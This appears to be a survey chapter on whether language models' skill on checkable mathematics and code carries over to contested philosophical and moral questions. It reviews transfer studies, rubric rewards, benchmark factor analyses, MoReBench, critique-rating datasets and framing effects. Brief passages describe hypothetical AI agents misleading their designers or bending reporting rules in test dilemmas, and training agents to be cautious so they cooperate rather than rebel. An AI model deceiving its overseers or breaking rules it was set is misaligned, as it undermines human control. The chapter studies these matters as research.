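The open-ended scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response to another model's. Training on mathematics with an answer check gave about 70% of the gain on Arena-Hard that training on conversations gave, and 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. More checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many web questions with an answer check, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

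Training on conversations also improved mathematics and programming. The copy that trained only on conversations did about as well at both as the copy that trained on mathematics. Reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% for both copies. So training on checkable answers isn't the only way to improve reasoning, and for this small model it wasn't clearly better than training on conversations.

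The open-ended tests are still a poor substitute for open questions in philosophy. The judge was another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and most requests to a chatbot are for things like advice or explanations, so a response can win by being clear and helpful. The reward model also learned from people's preferences, which are close to what these tests measure, so training with it had an advantage. That advantage did not come only from length and formatting, because it remained when the scoring discounted both. Training on mathematics with an answer check left the score on graduate-level science at 43.4%, while Huan and colleagues had found a gain of 15 points with a larger model and about ten times as many problems.

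### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, like the marking guide for an exam essay. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, uses rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where a good answer has several parts and no program can check it. Each question has its own rubric, and the model earns more reward the better its response meets the criteria. Checking a final answer against a known one is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

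A rubric for an essay on the Repugnant Conclusion might give 3 points for stating Parfit's argument correctly, 2 for saying which premise the essay rejects, and 1 for discussing what rejecting that premise implies. If the reward were the share of available points, an essay that met only the first two criteria would earn 5/6, whichever premise it rejected.

Rubrics can also catch bad reasoning behind correct answers. In a study described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, rubrics took marks off for spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer check would have accepted. In another study, using answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either method alone. Yin and colleagues got a similar result with a reward model instead of rubrics. When half the questions were mathematics with an answer check and half were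 conversations with a reward model, the copy scored 81.0 on mathematics and 76.3 on Arena-Hard, close to the best score on each.

A philosophy rubric can reward only what its author chooses to include. Most philosophers would accept a criterion for stating Parfit's argument correctly. But a criterion that penalized rejecting mere addition would build in the author's choice of premise, and a model trained on it would learn that choice along with the reasoning skills.

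### Training a new attitude to risk

None of these studies graded models' arguments about contested questions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, graded such arguments before and after training, although they were training an attitude toward risk rather than a subject. They wanted AI agents that are cautious with their own money and other resources, because a cautious agent might accept modest pay for cooperating with people when a bolder one would take the risk of rebelling.

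They described the attitude in a short first-person text. An agent with this attitude takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but it also takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. They then put the text in the prompt of one copy of the model and trained a second copy, without the text, to respond as the first would, using 960 situations involving uncertain decisions. On Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, the share of choices that fit the target attitude rose from about 10% early in training to as much as 86%.

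Conceptual reasoning was measured with the dataset of rated arguments that Cooper and colleagues built. Each model rated 747 critiques, reading each one alongside the position it criticized and rating it on seven qualities, such as how central and how strong it was. The score is the average distance between the model's ratings and a human expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Model | Before training (95% interval) | Twelve risk-averse versions | Version with an unrelated character |
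|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 (0.339 to 0.372) | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 (0.301 to 0.335) | 0.310 to 0.324 | 0.347 |

Training for caution produced no measurable change on either model. All twelve caution-trained versions, from different wordings of the text, scored within the untrained model's interval. The only version outside it was trained to act as the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, and it rated critiques slightly worse on both models. The result covers only the Gemma models. Most of the larger Qwen model's responses hit the length limit before giving a rating, so the researchers reran the Qwen models on fewer critiques, and those scores are not comparable. The test also measures how well a model rates arguments, which is easier to score than how well it writes them.

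Decision theorists disagree about how much risk a rational agent should accept. In effect, the training changed the Gemma models' position on that question, but their ratings of arguments stayed as accurate as before. This fits the distinction between ability and disposition, since a score for judging arguments would not have shown the change in attitude.

The training may also have shifted other attitudes. On DTBench's decision-theory questions, Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with evidential decision theory (EDT) fell from 63% to between 48% and 57%. But agreement also fell to 47% in a version that learned to seek risk, so caution probably didn't cause the drop.

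### A common factor behind benchmark scores

A different kind of evidence comes from comparing many models across many benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Capabilities Index describes a single scale of general capability that combines 41 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses these numbers so that they predict the actual scores as well as possible:

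expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

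Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number per model summarizes benchmark performance well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. That sum accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The highest weights go to graduate-level science (0.30), code editing (0.29) and competition mathematics (0.28). The hardest level of FrontierMath has a weight of 0.19. Tests of operating a computer, understanding videos and playing the factory-building game Factorio have weights no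 higher than that, so they are less closely tied to the rest. Many models had taken only some of the tests, and the analysis filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger common factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark's loading, meaning its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. If two benchmarks have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. A benchmark with 75% of its variance explained has a loading of √0.75, or about 0.87, so two such benchmarks should have a correlation of about 0.75. This is close to Epoch AI's median, although the two analyses used different benchmarks and methods. The number of factors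 is not settled. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another that found only one.

None of the benchmarks that Epoch AI names in these analyses consists of open questions. They include science questions with answer keys, programming tasks with automatic tests and games with measurable progress. Epoch AI requires a score between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, whose ratings have no upper limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions new benchmarks on cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, among others, but these don't extend the range to open questions, and even forecasts can eventually be checked.

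The loading of a test of open questions is therefore unknown. If expert marks for philosophical arguments had a loading of 0.5, their correlation with a typical benchmark would be about 0.5 × 0.87, or 0.43. If the loading were 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.09, and strong benchmark scores would predict almost nothing about those marks.

### Growing up together or helping each other

A common factor in benchmark scores does not show that training on one subject improves another. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because newer models would beat older ones at mathematics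 and at medicine whether or not learning mathematics helped with medicine.

Release dates make the problem worse. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models from many years, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test. A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests agree among models from the same time:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

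Here r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with release date. If r is 0.73 and a and b are both 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.73 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.25. If a and b are both 0.6, it is (0.73 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.58. A low partial correlation would not prove that the world is contingent, because if general ability has grown over time, removing the effect of release date also removes some of the variation in ability.

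The second-largest component of Epoch AI's analysis, which is only borderline significant, provides some evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it do relatively well on long computer tasks and relatively poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on training Claude to write code and carry out tasks, and the models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and says developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

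The controlled studies can separate the two explanations because they compare copies of the same model that differ only in training. They found transfer from mathematics to programming, and weaker or less consistent transfer to science. The one study that tested logic puzzles found almost no transfer to them. So both explanations are partly right, and how much training on mathematics helps depends on the subject.

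Applying this method to open questions would take one more experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on something unrelated to reasoning, then ask both copies and the original to criticize philosophical arguments. Experts would grade the critiques without knowing which model wrote them. Huan and colleagues did the training part, and Dhoot and colleagues have shown that ratings of arguments can be compared before and after training.

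## Tests of AI reasoning on contested questions

Contested questions, such as whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, have no agreed answer to grade against, so researchers have scored language models on which considerations they mention, whether they can tell a good objection from a bad one, and whether their answers change when a question is reworded. Many of the same models have published scores in mathematics and programming, so researchers can compare the two sets of results.

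### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) graded the considerations that models raised about the 1,000 moral dilemmas in *MoReBench*. In some, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. In others, the model must act on its own, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each dilemma offers two actions, and a reasonable person could defend either.

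The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria and a second expert reviewed it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in all, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically detrimental). In one dilemma, an AI system could help more people in crisis if it misled its designers. A criterion weighted +3 requires the response to consider the system's obligations to the patients who will rely on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning covered the designers at length but left out the patients, so it missed the criterion.

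A response's score is the share of the total weight it earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and -1. A response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third scores (3 + 1) / 6, or 67%.

Checking every response by hand would take too long, so Chiu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-oss-120b, decide which criteria each response met. They first compared its decisions with those of human graders on 7,176 criteria. The model scored 77.2 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 100, and a second human grader scored 74.9.

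A rubric for an open question should not reward one conclusion over the other. Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics did so on 30 dilemmas, having experts write a high-quality analysis of about 500 words for each of the two actions. The two sets of analyses scored 53% and 55% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to detect a bias of a few points, but they would probably have revealed a large one.

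Chiu and colleagues also wrote 150 examples that ask the model to reason within a named theory. Final answers averaged 77.4% for Kantian ethics and 76.0% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 68.8% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on terms that self-interested people would agree to. The researchers suggest that models may do well on the better-known theories because academic writing discusses them more. These questions are conditional on a theory, so they are closer to the closed end of the scale than the dilemmas are.

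### Fourteen models and a wide margin of error

Chiu and colleagues compared 14 models' moral reasoning scores with their results on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions in many subjects) and Chatbot Arena (users' preferences). In the main analysis, the correlations ranged from -0.245 to 0.216. They concluded that none of these tests predicts performance on moral reasoning.

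Fourteen models are not enough to support a conclusion that strong. The usual way to find the margin of error for a correlation r across n models is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert back. For r = 0.216, z is about 0.219 and the margin is 1.96 / √11, or 0.591. The interval for z therefore runs from about -0.371 to 0.811, which corresponds to correlations from -0.36 to 0.67.

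| Text scored | Lowest correlation (95% interval) | Highest correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking traces | -0.245 (-0.69 to 0.33) | 0.216 (-0.36 to 0.67) |
| Final answers | -0.115 (-0.61 to 0.44) | 0.429 (-0.13 to 0.78) |

With 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be clearly different from zero. A study of this size would find a correlation of 0.216 or less about a quarter of the time if the true correlation were 0.4, and about 6% of the time if it were 0.6. The results are therefore evidence against a correlation as high as 0.9, but they are compatible with a moderate one. The models come from only six families, so they are not 14 independent cases. They are also all reasoning models from 2025, and this restricted range may have lowered the correlations.

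The table has two rows because Chiu and colleagues scored both the thinking trace, which each model writes before it answers, and the final answer, which the user reads. The main analysis uses the traces, but for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini the available trace is usually a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the 14 models on traces, with 36.1%, and fifth on final answers, with 74.3%. Its low trace score probably reflects the summary, since it seems unlikely that the model would reason so poorly and then answer so well. Across the 14 models, the correlation between trace scores and answer scores was only 0.21.

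Comparing final answers is therefore fairer, and Chiu and colleagues report that comparison in an appendix. The highest correlation there is 0.429, which is weak evidence of a link between skill on closed questions and skill on open ones. The average model met 85% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 65% of those for explaining how the considerations relate to each other.

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report a score corrected for length, which is the average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters.

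| Model | Thinking trace (%) | Final answer (%) | Length of final answer (characters) | Corrected answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 77.6 | 5,995 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0 | 75.6 | 4,802 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 74.3 | 6,098 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 4,019 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 65.5 | 2,274 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 2,069 | 30.6 |

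The correction for answer length moves Claude Sonnet 4 from the lowest score of all 14 models to the highest. It assumes that a model should score twice as high for writing twice as much. This penalizes long answers too much, because writers normally make their most important points first and scores can't exceed 100%. Without the correction, the correlation between answer length and score across the 14 models is about 0.75. This comes almost entirely from the two Claude models, which wrote the shortest answers and scored lowest. Among the other 12, the correlation is about 0.12. Length may therefore explain why the Claude models did badly, but not much of the difference among the rest.

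### The reply from Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the scores are low because of how Chiu and colleagues asked the questions and wrote the rubrics. An essay on a dilemma doesn't mention every relevant consideration, and the writer may have thought of the ones left out. The experts, by contrast, were listing everything a good answer might include. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and GPT-oss-120b checked how many of the experts' criteria expressed a moral point that the model's rubric also contained.

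| Model | Human criteria captured by the model's own rubric (%) | Score for an ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar take the first column as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge to find most of the considerations philosophers find. But the measure hardly separates the models. Mistral 7B, which is tiny and old by 2026 standards, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either spotting moral considerations is easy for almost any language model, or the measure is too loose. A long list that mentions the people affected, the likely consequences, honesty and possible compromises would match part of nearly any rubric. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's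 list for one dilemma with the human rubric for another. If mismatched lists also captured 70% of the criteria, most of the 81% to 89% would reflect generic considerations.

The models differ more clearly on ordinary answers, where the three frontier models scored 68% to 72% and the four small ones 54% to 58%. Scores are therefore linked to general capability across this wider range of models, though size doesn't explain the link. In a larger test on all 500 public dilemmas, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4% and Gemma 3 4B 69.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 70.2%. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models learn most of their moral concepts from their original training text, and that later training determines how well they use them in an answer.

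Their second argument is that many rubric criteria did not follow the instructions given to the experts, which said that each criterion should cover one aspect and describe what most good responses would include. Some criteria combined several demands, such as naming a consideration and explaining how it affects the whole decision. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rewrites. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

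Making a criterion less demanding will nearly always raise scores, so the increase alone does not show that the original scores were unfair. That depends on whether the removed demands were irrelevant. Some probably were, such as a requirement to phrase something in a particular way. But explaining how a consideration affects the decision is a large part of moral reasoning, and a rubric that drops this requirement is closer to a checklist. The rewritten rubrics also separate the models less. Scores ranged from 63% to 75% before the rewrite and from 84% to 92% after it, with Gemma 3 4B within a point of GPT-5.4.

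Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody can say whether 60% is good or bad without human answers to the same task. The expert analyses from the test for bias give a rough comparison, averaging 53% and 55%, while the models' final answers averaged 72%. The models wrote more, and 30 dilemmas is a small sample, but the experts' scores support the view that even careful philosophers normally score well below 100%.

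For 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one, a ratio of 2.26. Much of this difference concerns how the answer is presented. The largest group of extra items covers practical wisdom and framing, such as whether a response connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Without that group the ratio falls to about 1.6, and on consequences and harms the human rubrics had slightly more unique items. GPT-5.4 compiled the lists of unique items for both sides, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44.

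If Zhu and Lazar are right, the low scores in *MoReBench* are not evidence that models reason badly about ethics. But their results don't show that a strong record on closed questions predicts good moral reasoning either. LLaMA 3.2 3B is far worse than GPT-5.4 at mathematics, yet it listed nearly as many of the considerations. If almost every model can do this, models differ too little in this ability for their records on closed questions to predict much.

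### Rating objections to arguments

Listing considerations is only part of philosophy, and perhaps the easier part. Cooper and colleagues tested whether models can tell a good objection from a bad one. Their dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short position texts on subjects such as normative ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. The texts come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria and overall.

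One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain statements of fact. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. A better critique objects that the second premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, implies a moral claim: people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the better one 0.95 or more. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

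To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its ratings of two critiques of the same position with an expert's. If the model ranks the critiques in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings. The loss is 0.8 for reversing a pair that the expert rated 1.0 and 0.2, but only 0.02 for a pair rated 0.45 and 0.43. If the model rates the two equally, its loss is half the difference. The average loss over 856 pairs is the model's ranking error.

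GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083, Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090 and o3 at 0.094. GPT-4.1 scored 0.127, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.158. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, a little over twice GPT-5's. The 42 models tested were the leading ones of mid-2025 and many older ones. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and large models better than small ones from the same generation. Cooper and colleagues say this order fits other rankings of general ability, such as SimpleBench, but they don't report a correlation.

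This is the best evidence so far that skill on closed questions goes along with skill on open ones. But the margins of error are about ±0.02, so the order of neighboring models means little. The order also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 24th of 29 models, behind the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a different measure, which compares each individual rating with the expert's. That measure penalizes a model for being too generous or too strict overall, even if it ranks the critiques correctly.

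Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also do well by noticing differences in style, without understanding the arguments. Critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. A stronger model would probably also be better at noticing these differences.

### One main rater

The models' ranking measures agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. A model could score better either by judging arguments well or by sharing Cooper's philosophical taste.

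On 209 critiques that both had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the separate ratings, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other raters' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. The experts therefore shared a standard that GPT-5, the best model, was approaching but had not fully matched.

They also had four people rate the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two others rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently, and discussion settled nearly all of them. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This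 supports the researchers' claim that people disagree less about the quality of arguments than about their conclusions.

One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the claim that only interference by other people can make a person unfree. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and claims that the two are equally free or unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. All four understood the example the same way but differed on how convincing it was. They disagreed about which premises to accept, and a model can match either side only by sharing that side's intuition.

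### Longer thinking

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking. Some pairs were the same model with thinking switched on and off, and others were two related models.

| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
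| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking helped six of the ten, hurt three and made no difference to one. The average improvement was about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues found this surprising because they believe longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that companies train models' thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. The uneven transfer in controlled training studies fits that explanation.

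But o3-pro came second of 42 models and o3 came fourth, and OpenAI trained both heavily to reason before answering. That training may have improved their philosophical judgement, or they might simply be more capable models with better original training. Neither has a version without thinking, so nobody can separate the two explanations by comparing each model's results with and without it.

When Cooper and colleagues turned thinking off in Claude Opus 4.1, the model kept everything it had learned in training. If training on mathematics had improved its judgement of arguments, it could have been better in both modes, and comparing the two modes would not have shown the gain. The table is evidence that extra thinking time hardly helps on this task, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of training on checkable problems.

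Thinking time may also matter less for rating than for writing. A reader who sees at once that the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument misreads a premise gains nothing from five more minutes of thought. But in the study, showing a model some worked examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes, so the effect of thinking may depend on the prompt.

### Whether the answer stays the same

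Stability is the easiest of the three things to test. Researchers change something that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. If it does, at least one of the answers is unreliable, even if researchers don't know which.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people on moral dilemmas. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, even when doing nothing causes as much harm, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. The study also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, a bias that the people lacked. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Such a model answers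 "no" when asked whether it would leave the meeting to help, which means staying, and "no" when asked whether it would stay in the meeting rather than help, which means leaving.

According to *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), this bias does not mean that the model's moral judgement has shifted. The paper describes such effects with the formula

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

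Here P is the probability that the model chooses an action, θ is its underlying lean toward that action, and m is the effect of framing, which raises or lowers P depending on how someone asks. The value of s controls how strongly θ and m affect P, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose θ is 0.5, and m and s are both 1. One framing gives σ(1.5), or 82%, and the other gives σ(-0.5), or 38%. Someone who asked only once would think the model either firmly favored the action or mildly opposed it. Removing the effect of framing gives σ(0.5), or 62%, which is a mild preference for the action. So researchers can sometimes recover a stable view from unstable answers, but only by asking in every framing.

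In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's response. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up.

Some psychology experiments have found that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in four language models, three of them small. They put a short, unrelated story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral scenario. One set of scenarios had a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In these scenarios, Llama 3.2 3B became more than 30 points less likely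 to choose the better action after an unpleasant story.

The drop was smaller when measured against a neutral story, at most a little over 10 points for any model. Llama's choices got worse after every type of story, so the extra text itself probably caused much of its 30-point drop. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four, was less affected. Unpleasant stories still made its choices somewhat worse in the clear-cut scenarios, but the stories had no clear effect on its judgements of everyday situations or of conflicts that people had described on Reddit. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling a model to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

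This is limited evidence that more capable models are more stable, since it rests on one strong model among four. Within a family of models, the larger ones were sometimes more sensitive to the stories. Reasoning models are not always consistent either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two models about the trolley problem and the footbridge case 1,000 times each. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, while the reasoning model o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. On the footbridge case, GPT-4o never said yes and said no 89% of the time, but o1-mini split between yes (40.1%), no (19.4%) and refusing to answer (33.1%). Neither model was more stable in both cases.

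Researchers also have to decide which changes are irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the details of moral scenarios without changing the physical consequences, for example by spelling out that breaking a rule would prevent greater loss of life, describing screams, or changing the relationship between the people involved. A utilitarian would ignore the relationship, but many people think that a parent owes more to their own child than to a stranger, so a model that changes its answer when the relationship changes may be reasoning well. Almost nobody would defend changing an answer because of an option's label or a story about a bad smell.

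Chiu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of three models on 30 dilemmas with reasoning written by experts. The models changed their choice 1% to 10% of the time when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, and 81% to 92% of the time when the expert argued for the other action. This shows that the models' choices depend on the reasoning before them, which makes that reasoning more useful to read. But the experts had written a good case for each action, and the models mostly followed whichever one they were given. On a question with good arguments on both sides, a model's conclusion may depend largely on which argument it writes first.

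### Why the tests disagree

Chiu and colleagues found almost no relationship between scores on closed questions and moral reasoning, while Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models judge arguments better. The choice of models may explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues tested 42 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and a link with general ability is easier to see across a wide range.

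That can't be the whole explanation. Eleven models appear in both studies, and their ranking errors on critiques run from 0.080 to about 0.154, most of the range among all 42. If both tests measured the same skill, they should rank these 11 similarly, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero, whether the *MoReBench* scores come from final answers or from thinking traces. Claude Opus 4.1 is second best of the 11 at judging critiques and second worst by *MoReBench* answers. A thinking version of Qwen3-30B is fourth worst at judging critiques and second best by *MoReBench* answers. With 11 models the margin of error is large, from about -0.6 to 0.6, but a close relationship is unlikely.

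The two tests require different skills. The *MoReBench* rubrics reward answers that mention many considerations, so being thorough and writing at length both help. Rating a critique takes close reading and some logic. The Aunt Dahlia example is nearly a logic exercise, because the experts' verdict follows from what each premise means, and most people who work through it will agree. A strong record on closed questions should predict skill at that type of task, but there is less reason to expect it to predict how many stakeholders a model mentions when someone asks about a friend's cooking.

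The ratings of critiques therefore support only the limited inference that models with stronger general records are better at spotting flaws in philosophical arguments. The *MoReBench* correlations are too uncertain to support any claim except that there is no very close relationship. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that even weak models can list most of the relevant considerations in an everyday dilemma, so doing this well is little evidence of a model's skill.

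A better test would have the same models, ranging from weak to strong, write and rate arguments about questions such as the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers who disagree about the answers would grade the models' work, and researchers could calculate the correlation between mathematics scores and grades separately for each group of philosophers. If models with better mathematics scores earned higher grades from both defenders and opponents of the total view, the grades would probably reflect reasoning that both sides value. If they earned higher grades from only one side, the correlation would partly measure which side the stronger models happen to take.

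## Whether formal skill makes people better at open questions

Philosophers are the one group of people with long practice on both kinds of question. Most study formal logic as students and then spend their careers on unsettled questions. If skill on closed questions carried over to open ones, philosophers' judgements about contested cases should be measurably better than other people's. Researchers can't count correct verdicts on such cases, so they have mostly tested whether irrelevant factors change philosophers' verdicts, as others have done with language models.

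### Order and wording

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran an early test of this kind in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). As Schwitzgebel explains in a blog post, *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), they gave moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. Some scenarios were trolley problems. Others compared a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts.

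The order of the cases also seemed to change which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order.

The follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. The respondents were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two runaway-boxcar cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, the standard trolley case. The other was either Push, a version of the footbridge case, or Drop, in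 which the agent pulls a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path.

Respondents then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless something is done. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under program A. The two descriptions are equivalent, and both programs save 200 people on average.

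| Judgement | Respondents | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch equally bad | All | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch equally bad | All | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Both boxcar cases equally bad | Professors specializing in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Both boxcar cases equally bad | Other philosophers | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
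| Choose the gamble, program B | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Choose the gamble, program B | Non-philosophers | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

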